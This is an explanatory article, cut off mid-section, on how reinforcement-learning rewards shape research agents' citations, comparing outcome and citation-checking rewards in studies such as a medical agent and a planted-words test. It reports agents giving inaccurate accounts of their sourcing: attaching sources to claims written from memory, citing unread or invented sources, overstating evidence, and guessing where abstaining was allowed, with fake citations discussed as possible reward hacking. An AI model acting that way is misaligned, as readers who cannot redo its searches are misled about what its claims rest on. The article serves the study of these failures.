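# How training rewards shape the way AI research agents cite and report their sources

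## What is a research agent trained on, and when is its report faithful?

A research agent is a language model that takes a question, queries a search engine or document collection, reads the results, decides whether to search again, and finally writes an answer with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer such agents, usually under the name "deep research". *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes concise answers to objective questions from structured reports with citations on open ones.

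Readers rely on a research agent's citations because they cannot redo its searches. Whether the citations deserve that trust depends partly on how developers trained the model. Many now use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes text like the high-scoring attempts more likely. What the program scores therefore affects how reliable the citations are.

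### One training episode

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) set out the design that much later work starts from. It trained open Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. To use an example that isn't from the paper, an episode might start with the question "Where was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?"

The model receives the question and a fixed instruction to reason first, search if it lacks some knowledge, and then answer. It writes its reasoning and then a query, perhaps "architect Sydney Opera House", between two markers that signal a search. At the closing marker the training program halts the model, runs the query and pastes the results into the text. The model then continues from the longer text. One passage names the architect, Jørn Utzon, a second query returns a passage that gives his birthplace, and the model writes "Copenhagen" between the answer markers.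 The attempt ends there. It also ends if the model uses up its allowance of actions, in which case there may be no answer. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt this set-up with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the collection and three passages per query.

The trajectory is the full record of the attempt, including the reasoning, queries, returned passages and answer. The program compares the final answer with a stored reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Training then updates the model only on the text it wrote, because training it to reproduce the returned Wikipedia passages made learning less stable.

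This episode involves no citations. The agent answers with a word or a short phrase, and the closest equivalent to a faithful report is an answer that appears in the passages it retrieved. Agents that write cited reports go through the same loop but produce a longer final output, and the citations may or may not affect the score.

### Outcome rewards and rubric rewards

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer matches a reference. The strictest kind requires an exact match. A common alternative is the F1 score, which gives partial credit for the words that the answer and the reference share. Such scores take almost no compute and leave little room for dispute, but they need questions with one short, checkable answer. Xu and colleagues found that an F1 reward gave a missing answer zero, the same as a wrong one, and that their 7-billion-parameter agent drifted towards not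 answering. Small deductions for skipping the search or the answer fixed this. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) questions the default assumption that rewarding right answers also teaches good searching, and notes that it has been little studied.

Rubric rewards are used for reports, which have no single reference answer. A person or another language model writes a checklist for the question. For a report on home heating, the list might include running costs, installation costs and the effect of insulation. A judge, usually also a language model, decides which items the report satisfies, and the reward is the weighted share of satisfied items. How much this encourages honest sourcing depends on the items, so some developers add a separate score for citations, as in *DR Tulu* (2025), an agent trained to write long reports. Others combine rubric rewards with rewards for a correct final answer.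 The method in *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds a rubric score only for trajectories whose final answer is correct.

### From score to update

Most recent work on research agents turns the scores into updates with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and GRPO grades them against each other:

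advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the text of that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote in the attempt receives the same advantage.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the opera house question, and that this version of the task asks for a citation.

| Attempt | What the agent does | Score | Advantage |
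|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds a passage on Utzon's birthplace, answers "Copenhagen", cites that passage | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Finds no such passage, answers "Copenhagen" from memory, cites a page about the building's roof | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Finds the right passage, misreads it, answers "Aalborg", where Utzon grew up | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Finds nothing useful, answers "Sydney" | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives about ±0.87, but the comparison is the same.) Attempts 1 and 2 receive the same reinforcement, so the citation to the roof page is reinforced as much as the citation to the right passage. Attempt 3's search is penalized even though it worked.

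*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts trajectories into these same four types and derives a formula for the credit that finding evidence earns. Let n be the number of attempts, p the share that retrieved a passage containing the answer, σ the standard deviation of the scores, and Δ the accuracy of attempts with such a passage minus the accuracy of attempts without one. The advantages of the attempts that found the passage add up to n × p × (1 − p) × Δ ÷ σ. In the table, half the attempts found the passage, but accuracy is 50% with or without it, so Δ and the total credit for finding evidence are both zero. If the model guessed well enough from memory, Δ would be negative and the attempts that found the passage would receive a net penalty. The formula leaves out how strongly each token responds to the advantages,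 so it does not determine what any given update does.

When every attempt at a question succeeds, or every attempt fails, each score equals the group mean, so GRPO's advantages are all zero and the agent learns nothing from that question. In Liu and colleagues' run of Search-R1 on Qwen2.5-3B, about 75% of groups had identical scores for all five attempts by the end of training. If an agent answers correctly all five times but cites poorly, such a group does nothing to correct its citations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages on questions where nearly every attempt has the same result. Scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give the single success an advantage of +1.73, even if it was a lucky guess.

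Reinforcing well-cited and badly cited answers equally doesn't give the model an incentive to cite badly. If attempts that find good evidence also tend to be right, Δ is positive and an outcome reward favours them indirectly. This support fades as the model gets better at answering without the evidence, and how much that changes its citation behaviour has to be measured. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the main alternative to GRPO, has the same problem. It trains a second model to estimate the value of each step, but those estimates are based on the same final score.

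### Five tests of a citation

For example, a report on an invented bridge might contain the sentence "The Kelder Bridge closed in 2019 after inspectors found corrosion in its main cables," followed by a citation. A reader can ask five successive questions about that citation.

**Does the source exist?** An agent may cite a journal volume that was never published. In a fixed collection of documents, a program can catch this by looking up the identifier. On the open web, the usual substitute is checking whether the link opens, but a real source's link may fail because the page was deleted or is behind a paywall.

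**Did the agent retrieve it?** Suppose the citation points to the county's inspection report, a real document that none of the agent's searches returned. It passes the first test but fails this one. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this citation laundering and check for it by comparing the cited identifiers with the list of passages the agent received. They also took recorded trajectories from Qwen3-8B, swapped a citation for a nonexistent identifier or for a real passage the agent had never retrieved, and scored the result again. A reward based only on the outcome never gave the altered version a lower score, as expected, since the final answer had not changed. The retrieval check takes little compute, but it gives no information about what the passage contains.

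**Is it relevant?** The agent may cite a tourist page about river ferries. The page is real and came up in the agent's searches, but it has nothing to do with the closure.

**Does it support the claim?** A newspaper article on the closure would be relevant. If it gives the year 2019 but blames flood damage to a pier, it does not support the sentence. A source supports a claim if anyone who accepted the source would have to accept the claim. Checking this requires a close reading, and current systems do worst on this test. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research queries. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but only 39 to 77% of citations passed a fact check against the page. The language model that did the checking failed any claim it was uncertain about,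 so part of the gap may be claims it could not confirm. The study compares finished products, so it cannot show whether a particular training method caused the gap.

**Did the agent rely on it?** Finally, the agent may cite a published summary of the inspection that gives the year, the cables and the corrosion. The summary supports the claim, but the model may have written the sentence from memory and then looked through its search results for a source to attach. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They consider a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Their example is a page stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany. A model that took the fact from the page and a model that already had it in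 its weights produce the same sentence with the same citation, so a reader can't tell from the finished text whether the model relied on the page.

A citation can fail one test and still pass a later one. The inspection report that the agent never opened might say exactly what the sentence says, and then the citation fails on retrieval but passes on support. Wallat and colleagues also describe the reverse of post-rationalization, where the model did draw on a passage, but the passage does not contain the statement.

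Researchers usually summarize the support test with two numbers. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims, and citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that have a supporting one. If ten claims in a report need a source, eight have one citation each, and six of those citations support their claims, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. Deleting the two bad citations would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 60%. Wallat and colleagues add that citations on trivial statements, such as a restatement of the question, can badly skew such averages.

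Careful human checking is slow. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators each reviewed 20 trajectories, with about 155 actions and 286 claims in each, and one pass took 25 to 50 person-hours. A training run can produce tens of thousands of trajectories, so rewards that cover citations rely on a program or a judge model.

### Grounding and truth

A report is grounded when the evidence the agent retrieved supports its claims. A grounded claim can still be false, because the evidence can be wrong. If the inspection summary attributed the Kelder Bridge closure to the cables, but a later inquiry traced it to a cracked anchorage, the report's sentence about the bridge is well grounded but false. Attempt 2 in the table above shows the opposite case, a true answer without supporting evidence.

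The usual rewards measure either accuracy or faithfulness. An outcome reward checks whether the agent's answer matches a reference answer, which is a fair proxy for truth when the reference is right, but it does not test whether the answer is grounded in the sources. A reward that checks claims against retrieved passages does test grounding, but it would give full marks to an accurate summary of a bad source. An agent can therefore become more faithful without becoming more accurate, and neither reward directly measures its skill at choosing reliable sources.

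### Three ways a report goes wrong

Careless citation means attaching a real source to a claim without checking that the source supports it. The ferry page and the flood article are both examples, and in both cases the citation is unsupported. Laundering is also careless citation, even when the cited document happens to support the claim, because the agent has not read it.

An invented source is a cited work, page or identifier that does not exist. This fault is easier to prove than an unsupported citation, and it is open to any model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the point that a model needs no special loophole in its training environment to produce one, because a request to support a claim is enough to elicit a well-formed reference. (Reward hacking means raising a training score in a way the designers did not intend.)

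Overstatement is a claim stronger than its source. If the inspection summary had reported only suspected corrosion in one cable, the sentence about the Kelder Bridge would overstate it, even though it cites the best available document. Overstatement is corrected by weakening the sentence, whereas a careless citation usually calls for a different source. Overstatement is also the failure a lenient grader is most likely to miss. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), another method for training research agents, instructs its judge to count a statement as fully supported when "most information" in it comes from the cited snippet, and a sentence that presents a suspicion as a finding can meet that standard.

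## Does rewarding correct answers leave more claims unsupported?

The most direct measurement of how an outcome reward affects an agent's citations comes from a medical agent. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) compared a model before reinforcement learning with two trained versions of it, one given an outcome reward and the other a reward that also checks citations. The outcome reward made the answers more accurate but nearly doubled the share of claims that lacked a supporting citation.

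### One model, two rewards

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It could search clinical guidelines and drug labels, a database of linked facts about drugs and diseases, and abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. After up to eight searches, it wrote an evidence summary and then an answer. The prompt required it to cite a numbered search result for every factual claim in the summary.

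Before reinforcement learning, the team taught the model to search and cite by having it imitate examples. GPT-4o planned the research for 50,000 questions, and Qwen2.5-72B carried out the plans. The team kept the 38,000 trajectories that reached the right answer and whose evidence sentences a classifier judged to be mostly supported by the search results. Training with each of the two rewards started from this supervised model. Reinforcement learning then used 12,000 other questions, with GRPO comparing eight attempts at each.

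The team measured accuracy on about 7,000 questions, most of them multiple choice, from four medical benchmarks. They measured citations on 800 of these questions, 200 from each benchmark. For each question, three physicians read a shared pool of documents and listed the claims that a good evidence summary should contain. GPT-5.5 then checked each of the agent's claims against the search results cited for it, and compared the claims with the physicians' list.

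| Version of the 7B model | Accuracy | "Fabrication rate" | Evidence completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Outcome reward | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Citation-checking reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

These are averages over three random seeds. The original Qwen model, given retrieved passages without this training, had an accuracy of 59.4% and a fabrication rate of 17.7%. The agent trained on the outcome reward therefore cited worse than both the model it started from and the original Qwen model.

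Evidence completeness is an F1 score out of 100. It combines the share of the agent's claims that match a physician's claim with the share of the physicians' claims that the agent made. The fall from 65.1 to 58.7 could mean that the agent left out important evidence, added unimportant claims, or both.

### What the fabrication rate counts

A claim counts toward the "fabrication rate" if it has no citation, or if none of the search results it cites supports it. A true sentence that the model wrote from memory and left uncited therefore counts the same as an invented one. The agent cites its own search results by number, so the study does not measure how often an agent makes up a paper.

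Chen and colleagues do not report uncited claims and unsupported citations separately. The difference matters because a reader can easily see that a citation is missing, but has to open the source to discover that it doesn't support the claim. The models in the study cited sources for between 72% and 98% of their claims. If the outcome-trained agent cited sources for 72%, missing citations would account for 28 of the 31.8 percentage points in its failure rate. If it cited sources for nearly 98%, almost all of its failures were unsupported citations.

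One of the paper's examples concerns a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed diabetes and a past heart attack. The outcome-trained agent ran one search, found a guideline and correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. Its summary then stated, without a citation, that this class of drug had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a large trial. The trial actually found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The agent trained on the citation-checking reward searched three times, retrieved the trial's results and correctly reported 38% as the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. An outcome reward scores both attempts 1.

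The problem seems to go beyond missing citations. Two physicians reviewed 300 cited claims and judged 29.9% of the outcome-trained agent's claims unsupported, compared with 5.2% of the other agent's. The sample deliberately over-represented claims that GPT-5.5 had already marked as failing, so the review confirms the direction of the gap but cannot be used to estimate how common each fault is.

### The gated reward, term by term

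The citation-checking reward relies on a gate, a rule that withholds one kind of credit unless another condition holds. Here the agent gets credit for a right answer only if every claim in its evidence summary passes a check:

reward = accuracy × gate + 0.2 × validity + 0.5 × faithfulness + 0.1 × conciseness

- Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- Faithfulness comes from a classifier that estimates the probability that a claim follows from a given text. It scores a claim against each search result the claim cites and keeps the highest score. An uncited claim scores 0. If every claim scores above 0.7, faithfulness is the average over the claims. If any claim misses that threshold, faithfulness is −0.5, and the same penalty applies if the agent never searches or writes no claims.
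- The gate is 1 if faithfulness is positive and 0 otherwise.
- Validity is the share of searches that returned text relevant to the query.
- Conciseness is minus the share of the search budget used.

Suppose the agent answers correctly after three of its eight searches, just under 40% of the budget. All three searches returned relevant text and its claims average 0.9. The reward is

1 + (0.2 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.9) − (0.1 × 0.375) = 1.61

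If one claim drops below the threshold, the gate closes and faithfulness becomes −0.5. The reward is now

0 + (0.2 × 1) − (0.5 × 0.5) − (0.1 × 0.375) = −0.09

A single bad claim lowers the reward by 1.70 points, 1 from lost accuracy credit and 0.70 from the faithfulness term. The threshold applies to each claim because an average would let several well-supported claims make up for an unsupported one.

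The effect on training depends on how GRPO ranks attempts. The table below shows both rewards for four attempts at one question, each with the same three searches.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all claims supported | 1 | +1 | 1.61 | +1.58 |
| Right answer, one claim unsupported | 1 | +1 | −0.09 | −0.86 |
| Wrong answer, all claims supported | 0 | −1 | 0.61 | +0.14 |
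| Wrong answer, one claim unsupported | 0 | −1 | −0.09 | −0.86 |

Under the gated reward, a right answer with one unsupported claim scores no higher than a wrong answer with one, and lower than a wrong answer with good citations. This strongly favors good citations over correct answers, which might not suit every use. It also gives the agent a reason to leave out any claim it might fail to support, although evidence completeness rose in this study.

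By contrast, *Chaining the Evidence* gives extra credit for well-cited statements only when the final answer is correct. A correct answer with poor citations still earns the basic credit, and a wrong answer earns nothing even if its citations are excellent.

### Which parts of the reward mattered

Chen and colleagues retrained the 7B model with one component missing at a time.

| Version | Accuracy | Fabrication rate | Evidence completeness |
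|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 75.12% | 4.7% | 82.6 |
| No gate | 74.95% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| No gate and no faithfulness term | 74.80% | 28.5% | 61.3 |
| No validity term | 73.42% | 6.5% | 79.8 |
| No conciseness term | 74.90% | 5.8% | 81.5 |
| Supervised stage also trained on retrieved text | 73.85% | 9.2% | 76.5 |

The faithfulness term accounted for most of the drop in fabrication. Adding it without the gate cut the fabrication rate from 28.5% to 12.8%, and adding the gate cut it to 4.7%. Without the gate, the right answer with one unsupported claim from the example above would score 0.91 instead of −0.09. That is still more than a wrong answer with perfect citations would score, which helps explain why some unsupported claims remain.

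No run kept the gate and dropped the faithfulness term, so it is uncertain how much the gate achieves without that term. The team did vary the term's weight with the gate in place. At a weight of 0.1, evidence completeness was 65.3, about the same as for the supervised model. It reached 82.6 at the chosen weight of 0.5 and 86.2 at a weight of 1, but at a weight of 1 accuracy slipped to 74.05% and the agent began to hedge. These figures suggest that the gate needs a sizeable faithfulness term to improve evidence completeness.

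Accuracy differed less between the first three rows than it did between seeds, so checking citations did not measurably reduce accuracy on these exam questions. *FaithMed* (2026), another medical project, also found no conflict with accuracy. Its training scored separate steps, such as acquiring relevant evidence and appraising it, and improved Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters across seven medical benchmarks.

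### How a combined score hid the decline

The outcome reward raised the medical agent's summary score but lowered its factual support, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the decline. The team had GPT-5.5 grade responses from 0 to 5 on medical correctness, relevance, factual support, internal consistency and overclaiming. The average of the five grades rose from 3.42 for the supervised model to 3.65 after outcome training. Factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82, but gains of 0.60 in correctness, 0.78 in consistency and 0.30 in relevance outweighed that drop.

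Overclaiming is the graded dimension closest to overstatement, and a higher grade means less of it. The supervised model scored 3.10, compared with 3.00 after outcome training and 4.40 after gated training. The 0.10 drop is weak evidence that outcome rewards teach an agent to overstate, but the 1.40-point gain from outcome to gated training is much stronger evidence that checking claims against sources reduces overstatement.

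The same masking appeared on 1,000 simulated patient consultations from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI built with physicians. Outcome training raised the overall score from 55.8 to 60.2, driven by accuracy, but the safety score went from 50.5 to 51.3, a change that could easily be chance. The gated agent scored 64.5 on safety. Averages like these may also hide the effect of a citation reward. When the *DR Tulu* team switched its citation reward off halfway through training, the average over four benchmarks was 61.2, compared with 60.6 with it on.

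### Answering from memory

Chen and colleagues call the failure "confident hallucination". They think the agent answers from what is stored in its weights and then writes an evidence summary to match, which Wallat and colleagues described as post-rationalization. Such an agent should be about as accurate without its evidence, so the team replaced every search result with text retrieved for a different question and measured accuracy again.

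The gated agent's accuracy fell by 17 points, from 75.1% to 58.5%, while the outcome-trained agent's fell by only 5, from 74.6% to 69.4%. The supervised model lost 8 points and ended at 61.3%. When the team replaced the search results with a notice that the search had found nothing, the gated agent again scored lowest, at 54.6%, compared with 57.9% for the supervised model and 67.8% for the outcome-trained agent.

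The paper attributes all the figures in this test to the 800 physician-annotated questions, but the accuracies with normal evidence are identical to the averages over the full benchmarks. The sizes of the drops in accuracy may therefore mix two sets of questions. The comparison between models that all received irrelevant text does not have this problem. Outcome training raised accuracy over the supervised model by 8 points when the evidence was irrelevant and by 5 points when it was real, as one would expect if the training mainly improved the model's ability to answer without evidence.

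Work on other tasks makes this plausible. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers improved models' recall of facts when they had no search tool and wrote no reasoning. An agent may also keep searching while it answers from memory, so its trajectory can look like research even if the searches contribute nothing to the answer. When *AdaSearch* (2025) re-evaluated Search-R1 on Qwen2.5-7B, the agent searched on every question, even where the model could have answered without help.

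The swap test measures whether the final answer depends on the evidence, but it shows little about how the agent produced each claim in the summary. The prompt also told the agent to state when evidence was insufficient, and an agent that did so would lose accuracy when given irrelevant evidence. Some of the gated agent's 17 points may reflect this caution.

It is also unclear why the citations got worse instead of staying as they were. Chen and colleagues argue that guessing from memory reaches high accuracy with less effort than using evidence carefully. But a pure outcome reward does not penalize extra searches or careful citation, so it gives the agent no direct reason to prefer the shortcut. The habit of citing, learned in the supervised stage, may have faded because nothing in the reward maintained it. Another possible cause is the effect Liu and colleagues derived, in which the credit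 for evidence shrinks. The faithfulness score fell steadily throughout outcome training while accuracy rose, which fits both explanations.

Outcome rewards can favour evidence over memory. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) controlled both by training very small language models, most with about 10 million parameters, on text puzzles in which a familiar tool usually works but occasionally stops working for good. When the rule changes 5% of the time, the best choice after two failures is to try a different tool. The models did so 56% of the time before reinforcement learning and 77% after it, so the reward pushed them towards the evidence.

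The result reversed when switching was rare in the training games. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and reinforcement learning cut the model's already small chance of switching by between a quarter and a half. The reward strengthened whichever behaviour already succeeded often enough to influence training. On medical exam questions, a model can often recall the answer, so careful reading of the evidence may seldom determine whether an attempt succeeds. This extrapolates from puzzles to medicine, but it is a reason to expect the effect to vary with the questions.

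### Replications and contrary results

Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen2.5-14B. The fabrication rate rose from 15.2% to 30.5% under the outcome reward and fell to 4.3% under the gated reward. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 77.8% under the outcome reward and to 78.4% under the gated reward. The result is therefore not limited to one model size, but the same team ran both experiments with the same data and the same test.

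The closest independent result is about short answers rather than citations, but a short answer given without evidence is equivalent to an unsupported claim. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 recipe, then deleted every passage they could find in the document collection that answered a test question. The prompt allowed the model to abstain, and it did so on 47% of these questions before training and on between 3% and 14% after 100 training steps, across three seeds. Abstaining earns no more reward than a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

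In the same study, outcome training made the agent less cautious about answering, but this was partly an improvement. The models abstained only 5 to 10 points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present, so much of the untrained model's caution had little to do with missing evidence. Training also made the agent better at finding evidence. When the collection contained one planted passage with a false answer, the trained agent reached the passage with the true answer in 72% of trajectories, against 53% for the untrained model. With eight planted passages, the figures were 31% and 20%.

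*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) covers models that cite their sources. Without a penalty for bad citations, training drove Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to answer nearly every question on three datasets, although only 64%, 30% and 21% of the questions were answerable from the documents provided.

Other studies find poor grounding in agents trained with outcome rewards but don't show that the rewards made it worse. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, had a judge decide whether an agent's reasoning after each search made proper use of the text it had just received. Search-R1 on Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.608 on average over seven question sets. Adding a reward for this property raised the score to 0.697 and accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%. They did not compare either agent with the model before reinforcement learning. A version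 of Search-R1 with an extra reward for correct formatting scored only 0.363 at almost the same accuracy. After a search, it often wrote its next query without any reasoning about the passages. A small change to a reward can therefore alter how an agent uses evidence while barely changing its accuracy.

The clearest contrary result is from *Clearing the FoG* (2026), which trained agents with 3 or 4 billion parameters to search a knowledge graph. Reinforcement learning without a reward for evidence slightly raised the share of supporting facts the agents retrieved, by 2.3 and 1.6 points on two benchmarks, compared with the supervised models they started from. Adding the evidence reward raised it by a further 5.4 and 7.2 points. Even without the evidence reward, the agents were rewarded for valid search steps, so this was not a pure outcome reward, and retrieving a fact is not the same as citing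 it properly. Still, their starting point was comparable to the medical agent's, and their evidence did not deteriorate. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tested whether agents rely on the text they cite and likewise found no detectable difference between outcome-trained agents and their base model.

Training can also make an agent stop searching altogether, which is a different failure. In *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), a system that divides research among several agents, outcome training of the searching agent went well for 200 steps and then collapsed. Between steps 300 and 400, the share of runs with no search rose from 0.5% to 100%, and exact-match accuracy fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. Anyone monitoring accuracy would have had a warning, unlike with the medical agent, whose accuracy improved as its citations got worse.

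The case that outcome rewards degrade citations therefore rests mainly on one preprint from August 2026. It covers one domain, and its citation benchmark was new and built by the same team. All of its training questions had short answers that a program could check, so it provides little evidence about agents trained to write long reports. Chen and colleagues expect the damage to be worst where a model already knows the answers, and milder on rare diseases or new drug interactions, but they did not test this. If they are right, larger models should have more opportunity to bypass the evidence because they know more medicine, but the study tested no model above 14 billion parameters. The fabrication rate rose by 15.3 points in both the 7B and 14B models, which gives no sign of such a trend.

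## Do trained agents rely on the sources they cite?

Readers usually assume that a cited source supports the sentence and that the writer got the claim from that source. Checking whether the source supports the sentence tests only the first assumption, so it cannot detect post-rationalization, where the agent writes a claim from memory and then attaches a source that agrees with it.

Post-rationalization, in which an agent writes a claim from memory and then cites a source for it, does little harm when a reader checks the source and finds that it supports the claim. The harm comes when nobody checks, because the source may say something different. Suppose an inspection summary dates the Kelder Bridge closure to 2018, but the model remembers 2019. An agent working from the summary would write 2018, while one working from memory would write 2019 and still cite the summary. The two agents look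 the same when memory and source agree, so good citations on familiar facts are weak evidence of good citations on new or obscure ones.

Wallat and colleagues describe systems that write an answer first and then look for supporting documents, so the citations cannot reflect how the model reached the answer. A research agent reads before it writes, which makes faithful citation possible but doesn't ensure it.

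### The planted-words test

Researchers can't observe reliance directly, so they alter the evidence and watch what happens to the citation. Wallat and colleagues estimated in this way that up to 57% of the citations from Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, were post-rationalized. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan rebuilt the test for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and for three search agents that other teams had trained from it: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Because all four models share the same starting weights, any difference between them comes from the later training. The test has three steps:

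1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages. The prompt requires every sentence to end with exactly one citation.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer and appends them to a passage that the sentence did not cite. The model then answers the same question again, with the altered passage among the five.
3. The program finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original one and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

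In one case, the question was who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The base model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article on Ledger. Another of the five passages summarized the plot of an episode of a Batman television series and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The program appended the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to this summary. The model then gave the same answer but cited the television episode, although the Ledger passage was still there, unchanged.

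A model would have reason to switch if it chose its citations by looking for passages that contain the right words, but not if it chose them by reading for meaning.

### The control

A raw count of switched citations can mislead, because a model might cite the altered passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran every test a second time without the planted words and subtracted the result:

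attributable rate = share citing the passage with planted words − share citing it without them

In the main version of the test, the second term is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original passages exactly, and the model always outputs its most probable next word, so it reproduces its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that claim. Khan and Bhuyan checked 10,720 records and found six exceptions, all from answers that repeated a sentence.

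The control matters more in two other versions. In one, the program replaces an uncited passage with a passage from a different question before planting the words. Without planted words, models cited the substituted passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases, so nearly all of the effect there comes from the planting. In the other version, the program plants the words in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. If the scoring counts a citation anywhere in the new answer, the base model cites the altered passage between 79% and 90% of the time, compared with 100% without planted words. The rates are high because the test selects passages that the model had already cited, so they aren't evidence of post-rationalization.

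Khan and Bhuyan also dropped a filter from the original test, which counted only answers that repeated the planted words. The model had written those words in the first place, so they reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing was planted. The missing filter and the different model both make the 57% figure for Command R+ hard to compare with the rates below.

### Outcome training barely moved the rate

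The table shows the attributable rate in the main version of the test, in which the words are added to a passage that the model had retrieved but not cited.

| Model | NQ | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (base) | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Search-R1 | 12.8% | 13.4% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| ReSearch | 14.1% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| R-Search | 14.7% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 5.9% |

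The base model already follows the planted words for one in eleven to one in seven claims on the three Wikipedia-based datasets, so reinforcement learning did not introduce the behaviour. The rate is much lower on RAGTruth, which uses web text and elicits longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which of these differences was responsible.

Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ detectably from the base model on any dataset. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points, which is large compared with a base rate of 9% to 15%. For Search-R1 on QAMPARI, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to +9.7 points, so the data are compatible with outcome training having no effect there or doubling the rate. The study is good evidence against a large improvement but weaker evidence against a moderate decline.

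R-Search was worse than the base model on all four datasets. On RAGTruth the difference was 3.0 points, which doubled a low rate and was statistically significant (interval 1.2 to 4.8). The effect was weaker when the program planted the words in an unrelated passage, and no difference there was significant. R-Search's reward also credits steps along the search, so the result does not isolate the effect of rewarding correct answers.

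### Limits of the test

Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages instead of letting it search, so that differences in searching would not affect the comparison. This also removed the part of the process that outcome training changes most. An agent that searches for itself may stop early and fill the gaps from memory, which a test with fixed passages cannot detect.

The answer format was also unlike any the agents had seen in training. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of NQ questions and 52% of QAMPARI questions, compared with 30% and 37% for the base model. An agent that would normally have searched again may have abstained instead. The program then discarded any answer with a sentence that broke the one-citation rule. Of the 499 NQ questions, this left 238 answers from Search-R1 and 315 from the base model. If the missing questions were the ones where honest citation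 is hardest, Search-R1's rate would look better than it should.

A switched citation could also count as following instructions, because the prompt told the model to answer from the passages and the altered passage does contain the words the program planted. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check a sample by hand.

The test also measures how the model picks a citation more directly than it measures where the model got the claim. In the Ledger example, the model might have learned the answer from the first passage and then misplaced the citation. A model that answers from memory, on the other hand, may cite the best-matching passage and keep citing it when the planted words appear elsewhere. The rate therefore measures how easily surface wording changes which passage the model cites, and it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often a model writes from memory.

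### Two findings on outcome rewards

Khan and Bhuyan concluded that outcome rewards leave citation behaviour unchanged. Chen and colleagues found that an outcome reward nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims in their medical agent, MedAgent-R1. Both teams used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but their results are compatible because they measured different things under different conditions.

The two studies differ most in what they measured. Chen and colleagues counted claims with no citation as failures, whereas Khan and Bhuyan threw out answers with missing citations before measuring anything. If most of the medical agent's new failures were uncited claims, which the published figures allow, the planted-words test would have missed them. It would also have missed claims that were unsupported from the start, because it only records whether the citation moves.

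The models also differed in how reinforcement learning could make their citing worse. The medical agent had already learned to cite and kept writing citations throughout, so a careful habit could decay. Search-R1 wrote short answers without citations during its training, so that training could have changed its citing only as a side effect. Its base model also had no special training in citation to lose.

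The domain may matter too, since Wikipedia questions about obscure people and places are harder to answer from memory than medical exam questions. None of these explanations has direct experimental support, because nobody has run the planted-words test on the medical agent or counted unsupported claims in agents like Search-R1 before and after training. For developers, the findings suggest that an outcome reward does not protect citations and may make them worse when the agent writes citations during training.

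### Rewarding consistent reasoning

Several teams have tried to reward an agent for using its evidence. The mildest version checks whether the steps of a trajectory fit together. The evaluation in *Beyond Correctness* covers three links:

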